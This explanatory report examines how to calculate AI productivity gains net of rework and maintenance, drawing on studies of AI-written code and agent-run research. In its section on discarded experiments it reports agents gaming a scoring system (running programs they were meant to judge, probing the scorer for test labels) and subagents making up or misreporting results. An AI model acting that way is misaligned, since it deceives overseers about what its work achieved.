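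Much of the drop in the comment rate comes from the growth in code. Three times as many lines at 36% of the old rate gives about 1.1 times as many comments, so contributors who used AI probably received about as much written feedback as before, spread over much more code. This estimate is rough because it combines a median for regular contributors with a rate for all pull requests. Tests and boilerplate may also need fewer comments per line, and Bodkin and colleagues counted at most 20 comments per reviewer on each pull request, which lowers the rate for very large ones.

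For accounts that submitted pull requests in bulk, the share of pull requests with a human review fell from about half to under 30%. In projects that were active throughout, it fell less, to about 40%.

Fewer comments per line can mean less rework now but more later. Bodkin and colleagues worry most about whether people understand the code. They quote an OpenAI researcher, Daniel Selsam, who writes that he barely looks at raw code any more. When code that nobody has read breaks, somebody may have to read it for the first time, unless another agent can repair it. The study did not follow the code after the merge, so it can't show how often that happens.

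### Metrics that would reveal the rework

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 metrics that laboratories could track, mainly to see whether human oversight is keeping pace with automation. Three of them would also measure rework.

Their defect retrospectives come closest to measuring a maintenance rate. A company would take a random sample of AI-generated work, such as pull requests, analyses of experiments and records of how a training run was monitored. For each item it would record the kind of review, any defects and their severity, and whether they were found during review, before production or afterwards. If defects later turned up in 4% of the changes that a person had reviewed and 9% of those that only an AI had reviewed, the company could estimate how much skipping human review raises the defect rate. The estimate would be too low if developers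 sent their riskiest changes to human reviewers, as they probably should.

Chan and colleagues consider this one of the hardest metrics to collect. People and AI write many changes together, so the company must label who wrote what. Researchers can also disagree about what counts as a defect in an analysis, and existing checks may be better at catching human mistakes than AI ones. Companies may hesitate to publish the results because they could expose weak oversight. The proposal covers how long defects stay hidden but not how long people take to fix them, which is also needed to calculate a net speedup.

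Recording how researchers spend their time would supply many of the missing hours. Software on their computers would sort their activity into categories, including reviewing AI output and debugging it. A laboratory could then report that its researchers spend, say, 12 hours of a 40-hour week checking and repairing what agents produce. Chan and colleagues consider this moderately feasible, with privacy as the main obstacle. The software would miss thinking done away from the screen, and it would not show whether an hour of review was more tiring than an hour of writing, or how long the same work would have taken without AI.

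Randomised comparisons would address that last gap by giving the same research tasks to people working alone, people working with AI, and AI alone. Skilled participants are expensive, and the ability of those recruited varies from one round to the next. Test tasks also tend to be shorter and tidier than real research, so these experiments would probably miss most maintenance, as METR's trials did. Chan and colleagues add that a company might not want to publish a result in which people with AI clearly beat AI alone, because it could undercut the marketing of its agents. Recruiting would probably be as hard as it was for METR's second trial, and the results of researchers who had not written code by hand for months would partly reflect lost practice.

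## Discarded experiments in research carried out by AI agents

OpenAI's count of experiments per researcher goes up with every run, whether or not the run works. Subtracting every discarded experiment would also be misleading, because researchers learn a good deal from ideas that fail. A fair deduction depends on the type of discarded experiment. A valid negative worked as intended, and the answer to its question was no. An invalid run failed because of a bug or a wrong setting, so it gives no evidence about the question. A withdrawn result is one that people accepted and later took back. Two projects from 2026, in which AI agents did AI research largely by themselves, contain examples of each.

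### Two research questions and two rejected papers

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents the central questions of two papers that human researchers had written but not yet published, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. The researchers who wrote those papers, and so knew the questions well, then graded the agents' work as if it were a submission to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference.

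One question was whether researchers can control a language model's persona, meaning stable habits such as formality or caution, by changing the model's weights. The other was how to build a detector that warns when TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data, becomes less accurate because new data differ from its reference data. For each question, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days (including a one-day extension), $3,000 of credit for model use, and separate credit for GPUs.

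The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty GPU machines and ran hundreds of experiments. People stepped in only to fix a bug in the software that ran the agents, extend the deadline and ask for a more readable draft. But the authors rejected both papers, scoring the persona paper 2 out of 6 and the TabPFN paper 1.

The graders objected mainly to the choice of experiments. The persona agent picked its five traits by hand and measured them partly by counting typical words, which could make its control over them look better than it was. The TabPFN agent tested a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal could work. Viet Nguyen, who graded that paper, called this "a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy". Both graders also found the writing very hard to follow.

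The persona agent spent just over a third of its model credit and the TabPFN agent about 40%, so neither had run out of resources. The persona agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The TabPFN agent dropped six approaches within 14 hours and never fundamentally changed course afterwards. Both had access to an AI reviewer, which never accepted a draft in 15 rounds of revision. They mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims.

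To check whether the model or its software had caused the first agent's problems, Kirgis and colleagues repeated the TabPFN project with GPT-5.6 Sol running in Codex. This agent used a dataset with real changes in the data, whereas the first had relied mostly on artificial changes. It spent its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out hypotheses, and had little left to test a promising one at scale. It also ended with a negative finding, and the AI reviewer rejected its drafts.

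The study is small and covers only two questions. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and stronger models have appeared since. Some of the lead researchers are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself explosively, which they disclose. The agents had to submit a paper and could not report that the project had failed, which may have pushed them towards negative-result papers. But the graders' specific objections, such as the objection to generalizing from a few failed signals to all possible ones, don't depend on who wrote the paper.

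### What the agents discarded on the way

A rejected paper can contain valid negative results. Nguyen wrote that he knew from experience in the field that the signals the TabPFN agent had tried don't work. A colleague who didn't know this could have saved some time by reading the agent's results. The agent erred by claiming more than those experiments showed.

The same project had a lot of invalid work. Four rented GPU machines crashed repeatedly because a system directory was missing, and the agent found and fixed the problem itself. The bug in the agent software forced 14 restarts, each of which erased part of the agent's working memory. A test on a second model seemed to reverse the main finding until the agent checked the statistics and found a mistake. Across the runs, subagents (helpers that the main agent starts for parts of the job) made up or misreported results five times, and the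 main agent caught all five. These errors used computing time but hardly any human time, and none reached the final drafts.

The persona agent came closest to withdrawing a result. It built its paper around a main claim, then overturned that claim by comparing its method with a rival method that had the same training budget. Nobody else had relied on the claim yet, so only the agent's own work was lost.

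Kirgis and colleagues don't report how many of the hundreds of experiments were in each category. They released logs, so other researchers could try to make that count for at least one of the projects.

### Anthropic's project on weak supervision

Agents did much better on a problem with a clear score. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) describes nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents that worked in parallel for five days on how a weak model can supervise a stronger one. The weak model labels training examples, often wrongly, and the strong model learns from the labels. This setup stands in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves.

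The score is the share of the performance gap that a method recovers. If the weak model answers 60% of questions correctly and the strong model would reach 80% after learning from correct labels, a score of 23% means that the strong model reaches 64.6% after learning from the weak one, and a score of 97% means that it reaches 79.4%. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and recovered 23%. The agents recovered 97% in 800 cumulative hours, at a cost of about $18,000.

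The comparison favours the agents somewhat. They could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, so they could adapt their methods to the test data. The $18,000 covers computing and model use but not the time staff spent building the datasets and looking for cheating. Even so, these advantages do not easily explain a rise from 23% to 97%. The best method also recovered 94% of the gap on maths problems and 47% on coding problems. The second method the researchers transferred recovered 75% on maths but made results worse on coding.

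Wen and colleagues tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, and it gained half a point, which is within the noise. They suspect the weak result came from their own simple way of getting judgements out of the large model. *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), Anthropic's summary for a general audience, calls this the agents' most effective method. But the technical report says it recovered 78% of the gap on the original chat data, so the method that recovered 97% may never have been tested at production scale.

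This test is hard to classify. It was a valid negative if the method doesn't work on large models, but closer to an invalid run if the researchers set it up badly. Either way, it didn't make them withdraw the 97%, which still stands for the small models. But a company that had already counted the 97% as an improvement to its products would have to correct its figures.

The project also produced results that had to be withdrawn. On the coding problems, the strong model was supposed to judge whether a program was correct, but agents ran the programs to get the answers. On the maths problems, one agent noticed that the most common answer was usually right and skipped the weak model altogether. Agents also worked out some test labels by changing one prediction at a time and watching the score. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified such entries, which its scoring system had accepted. The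 researchers had not predicted these tricks, and after they patched the environment, agents found new ones.

The two projects mostly went wrong in opposite ways. Agents trying to raise a score sometimes produced false successes, while agents exploring an open question gave up too early on ideas that might have worked. Someone who checks only the agents' successes will miss the ideas they wrongly abandoned.

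### Which discarded experiments count as rework

| Outcome | Example | What to deduct |
|---|---|---|
| Valid negative | The signals inside TabPFN that don't reveal a drop in accuracy | Nothing |
| Invalid run | The four GPU machines that kept crashing | The run itself, plus the time and computing spent on diagnosis and repeats |
| Withdrawn result | Scores from agents that ran the programs they were supposed to judge | The result, the work of exposing it, and any later work that relied on it |

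Measures of research output shouldn't deduct valid negative results, because research produces them even when nothing goes wrong. A team that lost credit for each one would do best by testing only ideas it already knew to work. *FARS* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated research system that writes up a clear negative result as its own paper. But that makes a count of papers a poor measure of progress. *AI Scientist Mission Control (AIMC)* (2026) reports that FARS ran for more than 417 hours and produced 166 papers, about one every two and a half hours. Volunteers who reviewed 140 of them found that many had a narrow scope or weak methods.

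To be valid, a negative result must also come from an experiment that could have detected an effect. Many of the agents' early tests in the study by Kirgis and colleagues used small, artificial datasets, so they may have missed real effects. Repeating such a test properly is rework, even though the original ran without an error. *FIRE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark in which agents try to rediscover published findings, has separate error categories for bugs that corrupt results, experiments with too few samples, and sound experiments that the agent misread.

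Bugs do the most harm when nobody notices them, because the result then looks like a valid negative. *Agon* (2026), a paper on another automated research system, describes agents that drop an idea after one negative result, although a subtle bug is the more likely explanation. Wen and colleagues give the example of a method that scores badly only because its training became unstable. A search based only on scores might abandon the idea, while an agent that reads the training logs could correct a setting and run it again. The repeat would be rework, but losing a good idea would be much worse, and no log would record that loss.

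A result can be withdrawn months later, so a speedup calculated in the meantime is too high. The company then has to correct the earlier figure as well as the current one. But if a researcher records hours until a result has held up, those hours already include the failed runs and the corrections, just as the times in METR's trial included the clean-up.

### Why human research needs the same deductions

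People also write bugs, misread data and retract findings. Suppose a team's experiments in one month, with and without agents, turn out as follows (the numbers are invented):

| Experiments in a month | Without agents | With agents |
|---|---|---|
| Valid, answer yes | 5 | 10 |
| Valid, answer no | 10 | 30 |
| Invalid | 4 | 15 |
| Withdrawn later | 1 | 5 |
| Total | 20 | 60 |

The raw count gives a speedup of 3. Removing the invalid and withdrawn experiments from the agents' side alone leaves 40 against 20, a speedup of 2. Removing them from both sides leaves 40 against 15, or about 2.7. Treating every negative result as waste too, but only for the agents, would give a speedup of 0.5, as if the agents had halved the team's output. A net speedup also depends on the hours spent on the experiments in each row, which these counts leave out.

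Discarded experiments are harder to count for human researchers than for agents. Wen and colleagues point out that researchers usually publish only what worked, while agents' logs record every dead end. Comparing an agent's logs with a person's published papers therefore makes the agent look more wasteful than it is. Both human authors in the study by Kirgis and colleagues said that the agents' first hypotheses resembled their own early approaches, so the human projects probably had similar discarded experiments.

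The bias can also favour agents, because a developer can submit many generated papers and report only the acceptances. Trehan and Chopra (2026) avoided this in *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* by reporting all four of their attempts to have agents produce a machine learning paper. Three failed during implementation or evaluation, and a venue for AI-written research accepted the paper from the fourth.

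### Measured failure rates

There seems to be no published rate that sorts the experiments in agent-run AI research into valid negatives, invalid runs and withdrawn results. Wen and colleagues say their agents' logs keep every negative result, but they give no count. The available rates measure related things:

- *EXP-Bench*, a 2025 benchmark, asked agents to carry out 461 experiments from published AI papers. They got 20% to 35% on separate parts such as design and coding, but completed only 0.5% of whole experiments correctly. This figure is out of date, given how much engineering agents managed in 2026.
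- CodeScientist, an automated system from 2025, ran hundreds of experiments and returned 19 candidate discoveries. According to Tang and colleagues, 6 passed later checks. The other 13 resemble withdrawn results, except that the checks came before anyone relied on them.
- *ScienceIDE* (2026) had agents repeat tasks on scientific software. In 28% of the combinations of model and task, the first three valid attempts included both a success and a failure.
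- In *Autonomous Science Bench* (2026), which covers natural science, agents left 129 of 180 trials unresolved.

None of these rates can be used as a deduction for rework. An agent that fails a benchmark task has not necessarily run an invalid experiment, and the benchmarks don't show how often people would fail at the same work.

A failure rate doesn't measure how much time the failures took. In *ScienceIDE*, an unsuccessful attempt took 48.5 minutes on average for a Qwen model and 7.7 minutes for Anthropic's Haiku, so the same number of failures could take about six times as long with the Qwen model.

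Laboratories could probably automate much of the sorting if the software can inspect more than the agent's account of its work. Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, collected 800 research runs by agents and had human experts label the failures in 50 of them. A language model that saw only the transcript of a run found 63.5% of the failures the experts had marked, while an agent that could also read the code, logs and data files found 80.7%. A deduction based on that agent's labels would probably still be too small, because it would miss about one failure in five.

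## How to calculate a speedup net of rework and maintenance

To calculate a gross speedup, you need the hours a piece of work takes without AI and the hours it takes with AI. A net speedup also requires the survival rate and maintenance cost of the work in each case, which makes six numbers in total. None of the companies discussed so far has published all six. The ratio below was made for this text and is not an industry standard. It uses invented numbers to show how much each missing number could change a published figure.

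### Hours per lasting feature

Let *h* be the hours spent on one attempt at a feature, from start to delivery, including prompting, debugging and review. Let *s* be the survival rate, defined here as the share of delivered features that the team does not revert or rewrite within 90 days of delivery. Let *m* be the hours of maintenance that a surviving feature needs over a stated period, such as a year.

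If the team redoes every feature that fails, it spends *h* hours on the first attempt, another *h* on the fraction 1 − *s* that needs a second, another *h* on the fraction (1 − *s*)² that needs a third, and so on. The series adds up to *h*/*s*. With maintenance, a lasting feature costs *h*/*s* + *m* hours, and the net speedup is the cost without AI divided by the cost with AI:

net speedup = (*h*₀/*s*₀ + *m*₀) ÷ (*h*₁/*s*₁ + *m*₁)

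The subscript 0 means work without AI and 1 means work with AI. Suppose a feature takes 10 hours without AI and 5 with it, and the survival rates are 95% and 85%, respectively.

| Costs counted | Hours without AI | Hours with AI | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 10 | 5 | 2.0 |
| Plus failed attempts | 10.53 | 5.88 | 1.79 |
| Plus maintenance of 4 and 6 hours | 14.53 | 11.88 | 1.22 |
| If maintenance with AI is 3 hours instead | 14.53 | 8.88 | 1.64 |
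| If maintenance with AI is 8.64 hours instead | 14.53 | 14.53 | 1.0 |

The lower survival rate reduces the gross speedup by only about a tenth. Maintenance has a much larger effect, and the gain disappears once maintenance time with AI reaches about 8.6 hours, a little over twice the figure without AI.

The example may overstate AI's net speedup, because maintenance makes up only 28% of the cost without AI. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* cites an analysis by Boehm that puts maintenance at around 70% of the total cost of software. At that share, a feature that takes 10.53 hours to write without AI needs another 24.6 hours of maintenance. If AI-written code needed the same amount, the net speedup would be 1.15, and 19% more maintenance would eliminate the speedup. The 70% would be too high for this purpose if it includes improvements to old code as well as repairs.

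Dividing by *s* treats every failure as a total loss, but many failures are partial. If repairing a failed AI-assisted feature takes 2 hours, rather than the 5 needed to write it again, an AI-assisted feature takes about 5.3 hours on average before maintenance, not 5.88. A survival rate for lines of code can't be used as *s* either, because a developer who changes a quarter of a feature's lines has not lost a quarter of the work. If a team has recorded its repair hours, they are a better measure than any survival rate.

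### Two published formulas, and the price of the tools

*The Futzing Fraction* (Glyph, 2025) adds up the time to write a prompt, run the model and check the answer, plus the tool's price converted into time. It divides this total by the probability that the answer is good enough, then by the time a person would take without the tool. A result above 1 means that using the tool takes longer than working without it, once its price is counted as time.

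In his example, a task takes a person 45 minutes, while each attempt with AI takes 11 minutes: five to prompt, one for the model to run and five to check. If it takes two attempts on average, the fraction is 0.49, a speedup of about 2. At three attempts the speedup is about 1.4, at four there is almost none, and at five the person would have been faster alone. The formula has no term for maintenance and assumes unaided work is always right the first time. It also counts the minute the model runs, although a developer could use a longer wait for something else.

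Glyph thinks people who estimate these inputs from memory will make the tool look better than it is, because they underestimate the time they spend checking and overestimate how often the tool succeeds. He compares prompting to a slot machine. Users easily forget losing ten minutes on a useless answer, but they remember a prompt that saved four hours and may not notice that it came after six hours of failed ones. This is a good argument for timing a sample of tasks instead of asking people for estimates.

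In *Queue & AI*, Bartolucci and Vivo (2026) calculate the time an AI-assisted task takes as the review time plus the expected time for later fixes, which is the probability that an error escapes review multiplied by the hours needed to fix it. They show that AI can relieve an overloaded team only if this total is less than the time needed to do the task by hand and the team uses AI for a large enough share of its tasks. More review makes errors less likely to escape, but each additional hour helps less. A team that saves time by reviewing less may therefore just spend that time later on fixing errors.

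A ratio of working hours leaves out the time tasks spend waiting. For one reviewer who gets λ tasks an hour, the average wait before work starts on a task is λ*q* / [2(1 − λ*t*)], where *t* is the average time per task and *q* is the average of the squared times. Squaring gives rare, very long tasks a lot of weight. Suppose a task arrives every two hours on average and always takes an hour by hand. The average wait is 30 minutes. With AI, each task takes 18 minutes to review, but one in 20 needs another ten hours of repair. The average time per task falls from 60 minutes to 48, but the average wait rises to about two and a quarter hours.

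Bartolucci and Vivo also show that it makes sense for a busy reviewer to check fewer AI outputs, because each check delays everything else in the queue. A small pilot may therefore overstate how much code survives, and understate how much maintenance it needs, across a whole company where reviewers have less time.

Neither hours nor waiting time includes the cost of the tools. *ACEM* (2026), which proposes a cost model for software engineering with agents, faults earlier productivity studies for leaving out this cost and long-term maintenance. If each attempt with AI costs $50 and an hour of a developer's time costs $100, the tool adds half an hour to *h*, and the 1.22 in the example drops to about 1.16. Actual bills can be much higher. James Shore's *Are You Getting Your Money's Worth from AI?* describes an organisation of 170 people that measured a 2.1-fold gain in productivity while its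 heaviest users each spent $21,000 a month on AI. At $100 an hour, that would pay for 210 hours of work, more than most people do in a month.

### Why early measurements come out too high

Maintenance starts after delivery, so a team that has just adopted AI writes code faster at once but is still maintaining only its older, handwritten code. Suppose the team in the example has 1,453 working hours a month, enough for 100 lasting features without AI, and that maintenance is spread evenly over the year after delivery. In the first month with AI, maintaining the old features still takes 400 hours. In the remaining 1,053 hours, the team produces 179 lasting features at 5.88 hours each.

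| Month after adopting AI | Lasting features delivered | Apparent speedup |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 179 | 1.79 |
| 4 | 153 | 1.53 |
| 7 | 133 | 1.33 |
| 10 | 117 | 1.17 |
| 13 | 105 | 1.05 |
| Long run | 122 | 1.22 |

In the first month, the team might report a speedup of 2.0, since it would not yet know which features will fail. By month 13, it is maintaining a year of unusually high output, so its speedup dips below the long-run value before recovering, and measuring then would understate the gain. A company can avoid both errors by following each month's features for a fixed period and counting their upkeep toward the month that produced them.

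In Shore's *You Need AI That Reduces Maintenance Costs*, the lag is more severe because maintenance never ends. He assumes that a month's worth of code needs 10 days of maintenance in its first year and 5 days in every later year. Under these assumptions, a team without AI spends more than half its time on maintenance after 31 months. If AI arrives after three years and doubles both output and the maintenance each piece of code needs, output returns to its old level within five months and then falls below what it would have been without AI. If AI doubles output but maintenance per piece of code stays the same, the gain lasts 19 months. Shore says the exact numbers don't matter to his argument and invites readers to change them.

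He concludes that a team that doubles its output must halve the maintenance work its code needs. This requirement is stricter than the net speedup formula. In the earlier example, AI-written features that need the same 4 hours of maintenance as handwritten ones still give a net speedup of 1.47.

The results differ because the formula compares the hours one feature takes over a limited period, and Shore tracks how much new work a team can do each month while it maintains everything it has ever built. If upkeep continues forever, a team can maintain only so much code. With 2,000 hours a year and 5 hours of upkeep per feature per year, the limit is 400 features, however fast the team writes. A team that writes faster reaches the limit sooner and so has the use of those features for longer, which Shore's monthly productivity figure does not count.

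Shore also points out that a team can't escape the extra upkeep by giving up its AI tools, because it would still have to maintain the existing code but would no longer write new code as quickly.

### Code with a short life

A team owes less maintenance on code that it will soon stop using. Suppose the 4 and 6 hours of upkeep in the example are yearly costs that continue for as long as the feature is in use:

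| Time in use | Hours without AI | Hours with AI | Net speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| No upkeep needed | 10.53 | 5.88 | 1.79 |
| 3 months | 11.53 | 7.38 | 1.56 |
| 1 year | 14.53 | 11.88 | 1.22 |
| 2 years | 18.53 | 17.88 | 1.04 |
| 3 years | 22.53 | 23.88 | 0.94 |

The gain disappears after about two years and four months. The same tool, producing code of the same quality, could therefore be a good investment for a research team but a poor one for a bank.

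Much research code is short-lived. Karel D'Oosterlinck, who uses Codex for his research at OpenAI, describes using it to add one-off experiments to unfamiliar parts of the codebase (quoted in Willison 2026). The agent reads earlier discussions, collects useful changes from other people's experimental code, and connects the new experiment to the existing system. Researchers may not need that code again once they have the result. In that case its survival rate is irrelevant, and the share of experiments that gave valid results is a better value for *s*.

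*All insights*, by ayushjj, quotes a podcast in which Boris Cherny, the creator of Claude Code, said that the team constantly rewrote the program and that no part of it had existed six months earlier. Cherny thinks the next model will make much of the code around the current one unnecessary.

When AI makes writing code this fast, replacing code can take about as much time as maintaining it. In the example, rewriting an AI-assisted feature after six months, with no upkeep in between, takes 11.76 hours a year, compared with 11.88 for writing it once and maintaining it. Without AI, rewriting would take 21 hours and maintaining 14.5, so the team would clearly do better to maintain the feature. If a team chooses to rewrite, the speedup calculation must still include the hours spent on each rewrite, even if the team records them as new work.

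Developers often misjudge how long their code will last. Sculley and colleagues describe quick experiments whose abandoned branches stayed in live systems. The calculation should therefore base upkeep on how long similar code has lasted, not on how long its author intends to keep it.

### Costs that are easy to count twice

Each hour of work should be counted only once, but review is often counted twice. If *h* includes the reviewer's time and the changes they requested, subtracting review again makes AI look worse than it is. A measure of a whole team's output also already reflects review time, because experienced developers who spend more time reviewing deliver less of their own work. Xu and colleagues think experienced developers made this shift after Copilot's launch.

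Churn causes a similar problem, because *h* already includes the time spent on discarded drafts. If the team commits those drafts, treats the churned lines as failed work and lowers *s* to 80%, the calculated time per feature will be 1.25 hours more than the team actually worked.

Reverts can also be counted twice, once in the survival rate and once in the maintenance log. Suppose the 4 and 6 hours of maintenance in the example already include the time the team spent redoing reverted features. No separate adjustment for failed attempts is then needed, and the total is 14 hours without AI and 11 with AI, a net speedup of 1.27 instead of 1.22. The error is small here because most features survive, but it grows quickly as the survival rate falls.

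Time spent repairing code that predates the AI tools should not be subtracted from the speedup. If a team counted the hours it spends clearing a backlog of old bugs as rework on its AI-written features, it would record a benefit as a loss.

The most damaging mistake is to count rework and maintenance only on the AI side. In the example, this divides the 10 hours of a single unaided attempt by the full 11.88 hours with AI, which gives 0.84 and makes the tool appear to slow the team down. The same data give 1.22 when both sides include rework and maintenance. Rahman and colleagues found that people's code in the same repositories was modified at least as often as agents' code, so human work should not be assumed to need no rework.

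### Whether better models will make old code cheap to repair

In the example, the net speedup is 1.64 if maintenance with AI takes 3 hours and less than 1 if it takes more than 8.6 hours. People who expect different amounts of future maintenance can therefore disagree about whether AI saves any time.

In *Stop worrying about technical debt*, Charlie Graham, a founder who has built several products, expects maintenance to take much less work. A year earlier, he thought AI-generated code saved time at first but left a mess later. He changed his mind because newer models became good at cleaning up. When a strong new model comes out, he first has it search his company's code for security, performance and quality problems that older models missed. He therefore expects debt to last only until the next model, often a few months. He also thinks founders lose more by perfecting features that nobody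 turns out to want than by taking on technical debt.

Jesse Duffield makes a similar argument in *Negative-interest tech debt* (2026). He uses "interest rate" to mean how much harder a debt becomes to fix the longer a team leaves it. If AI improves fast enough, a bad design may be easier to fix in six months than today, even if much more code depends on it by then, which would make the interest rate negative. He calls relying on this a gamble and warns that companies that mistime it could become unable to ship anything new.

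Duffield's interest differs from Cunningham's, which is the extra effort that every later task takes until the team fixes the problem. A debt can have negative interest in Duffield's sense and still take more time overall if the team waits to fix it. Suppose a repair would take 8 hours now and 4 hours in a year. If the problem adds half an hour to each of 20 tasks in the meantime, waiting saves 4 hours of repair but adds 10 hours of other work. Waiting saves time on code that nobody touches, but developers could also leave such code alone without AI.

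Some evidence suggests that repairs are getting faster and cheaper. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Claude traced a crash to an obscure debugging setting and confirmed a fix in about two hours, a job that would normally take two to three days. In *Fixed or Deleted?* (2026), agents repaired rule violations in defective pull requests at an average cost of $0.06 to $0.91 per change, depending on the model. Giving them the findings of an outside checker raised this to between $0.17 and $1.73. These figures don't include the cost of a person's time to approve the fix, and untangling a confused design may be much harder than fixing a clearly defined rule violation.

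Shore disagrees, and so do some people who work with the most capable tools. Ryan Lopopolo's *Harness engineering* (2026) describes an OpenAI team that built a product of about a million lines in five months without writing any code by hand. The agents copied existing patterns in the code, including bad ones, and the team spent every Friday cleaning up. Lopopolo compares technical debt to a high-interest loan that is almost always better to pay off continuously in small amounts. The team wrote its standards into the repository and had agents regularly look for violations and propose small fixes, most of which a person could review in under a minute.

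Lopopolo estimates that the product took a tenth of the time it would have taken by hand. The Fridays are probably already part of the five months, in which case subtracting them would count them twice. Even if they aren't, including them would only lower the speedup from 10 times to 8. He adds that nobody yet knows how well the structure of such a system holds up over years, which is when Shore's losses arise.

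Lopopolo and Graham agree that AI can do the cleaning, but they differ on whether a team can safely postpone it. One risk of postponing it is that poor code may also hinder the models that are supposed to repair it. The Pragmatic Engineer reports that an analysis Cherny led at Meta found that code quality had a double-digit percentage effect on engineers' productivity. Cherny thinks this holds for AI-written code too, because a codebase left halfway between two frameworks confuses models as well as people. Graham also says that a codebase can become so tangled that neither a person nor an agent can reason about it, and that early architecture choices still matter.

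Developers who never learned how a system works might also be slow to repair it when an agent can't. *Coding on AI* (Tornhill, 2024) describes an experiment by Eric Klopfer in which students who used ChatGPT finished their tasks fastest but did much worse when they later had to solve the problem from memory. However, the experiment tested students, and maintaining software doesn't require people to remember it.

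Justin Duke, who runs the newsletter company Buttondown, takes a position between the two in Applied Cartography's *Just aim the cannon correctly*. He accepts Shore's view that maintenance compounds, but thinks the damage comes from using AI only to add features. He recommends assigning points to the annoyances in routine work, such as waiting for tests or switching between tools, and using AI to bring the score down. In the formula, this would lower *m* for all the team's code, including handwritten code. Shore also notes that AI that speeds up maintenance would help even if the code were no easier to maintain.

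If AI makes all maintenance faster, the speedup depends on the baseline. Suppose AI halves maintenance in the example, from 4 hours to 2 for handwritten features and from 6 to 3 for AI-written ones. The speedup is 1.64 compared with a team that uses no AI, which is the right figure for deciding whether to use AI. It is 1.41 compared with a team that writes by hand and uses AI only for maintenance, which is the right figure for deciding whether to let AI write the code.

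The evidence supports Graham on small, local problems, which agents already fix with little effort. It is much weaker on faulty designs, about which he is also cautious. An estimate that assumes repairs will get easier should therefore also include the result with maintenance taking as much effort as it does today. A future model can't undo an outage or a data breach that happened before the repair.

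### Four ways to net out the costs

A laboratory that wanted to publish a net speedup could get there in several ways:

| Method | What the laboratory would have to record | How someone could game it |
|---|---|---|
| Deduct measured rework | Hours spent on each change and each later repair, with a link from the repair to the change that caused it | Log repairs as new features, or postpone them until the measurement ends |
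| Time whole tasks | A list of tasks made in advance, a random choice of which may use AI, and all hours spent on each task until a fixed date after delivery | List only tasks that suit AI, or deliver a thinner version of the same task |
| Count only output that lasts or is used | Every delivered item, with or without AI, and whether people still use it on a fixed later date | Split work into more items, leave bad code in place, or choose a flattering definition of survival |
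| Have experts judge a sample | A random sample of work from both sides, with blind estimates of its value and the repairs it needs | Pick the sample or the judges, or polish the parts that judges look at |

Deducting measured rework gives all the inputs to the formula, so it also shows which cost is the largest. It is hard to do in a laboratory where almost nobody still works without AI, because the comparison would have to use records from before 2025, when the projects and staff were different. Linking repairs to their causes also takes judgement, since a bug may come from the way an AI-written change interacts with an older, handwritten one. Chan and colleagues warn that companies may define defects and human review differently, with one counting a quick glance as a review and another requiring a detailed audit. The companies' figures would then not be comparable.

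Timing whole tasks avoids most of these decisions because discarded drafts, debugging and repairs all count toward the total, however they are classified. METR's trials come closest to this method, but they stopped timing when the project accepted the work. A laboratory could have developers log any hours they spend on the same task over the next 90 days. It would still have to define the task's boundaries, and the result would leave out problems that appear after the 90 days. The method also fails when developers hold back the tasks they most want to do with AI, as happened in METR's second trial.

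Counting only lasting output takes the least work, because the laboratory can use existing records, but it is also the easiest method to manipulate without breaking any rule. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* lists nine choices that every survival study has to make, such as whether a change of spacing counts as a modification. The paper applies five published study designs to its own data and finds that changing a single choice was enough to alter each result. A laboratory could try several definitions and publish the one that gives the most favorable result, so it should commit to one before it looks at the data.

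Lasting output can also differ in value. In a note for METR, Thomas Kwa (2026) calculated that Anthropic's eightfold increase in merged code implies that coding agents alone more than doubled its researchers' effective output. This assumes that each line is as good and as concise as before 2025. If the new code takes twice as many lines to do the same job, the eightfold increase shrinks to fourfold before any deduction for rework. Kwa presents the conclusion as his own and says that others at METR disagree. Similarly, the share of code that AI writes may depend a lot on whether the count includes single-use scripts, according to Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*

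For AI research, a measure of progress can replace the count of lines. Chan and colleagues propose tracking how much computing power a company needs to reach a fixed level of performance. If it needs half as much as a year ago, its methods have become twice as efficient. Like Anthropic's test for a doubling of progress, this measure needs no separate deduction for failed work but misses technical debt that has not yet slowed anyone down. Chan and colleagues note that it also doesn't show why efficiency improved, and that the cause could be better data or larger training runs.

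Expert judgement can cover both value and quality, which other methods struggle to do. The judges must also review human work, as the maintainers in METR's review did, because people's own code doesn't always pass either. Automatic checks are a poor substitute for this kind of review. One study found that developers with Copilot completed 26% more tasks with no harm to quality, but Tornhill criticises it for judging quality by whether the program built successfully. Code can build successfully and still be hard to understand or change.

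Experts can also misjudge maintainability, which is hard to assess by reading code. Glyph warns that AI output tends to sound expert even when it is mistaken, so the signs people use to spot a careless colleague no longer work. A laboratory could instead time each judge making a small change to the sampled code, as Borg and colleagues did with their second group of developers. That would measure part of *m* directly, but it would take each judge hours rather than minutes.
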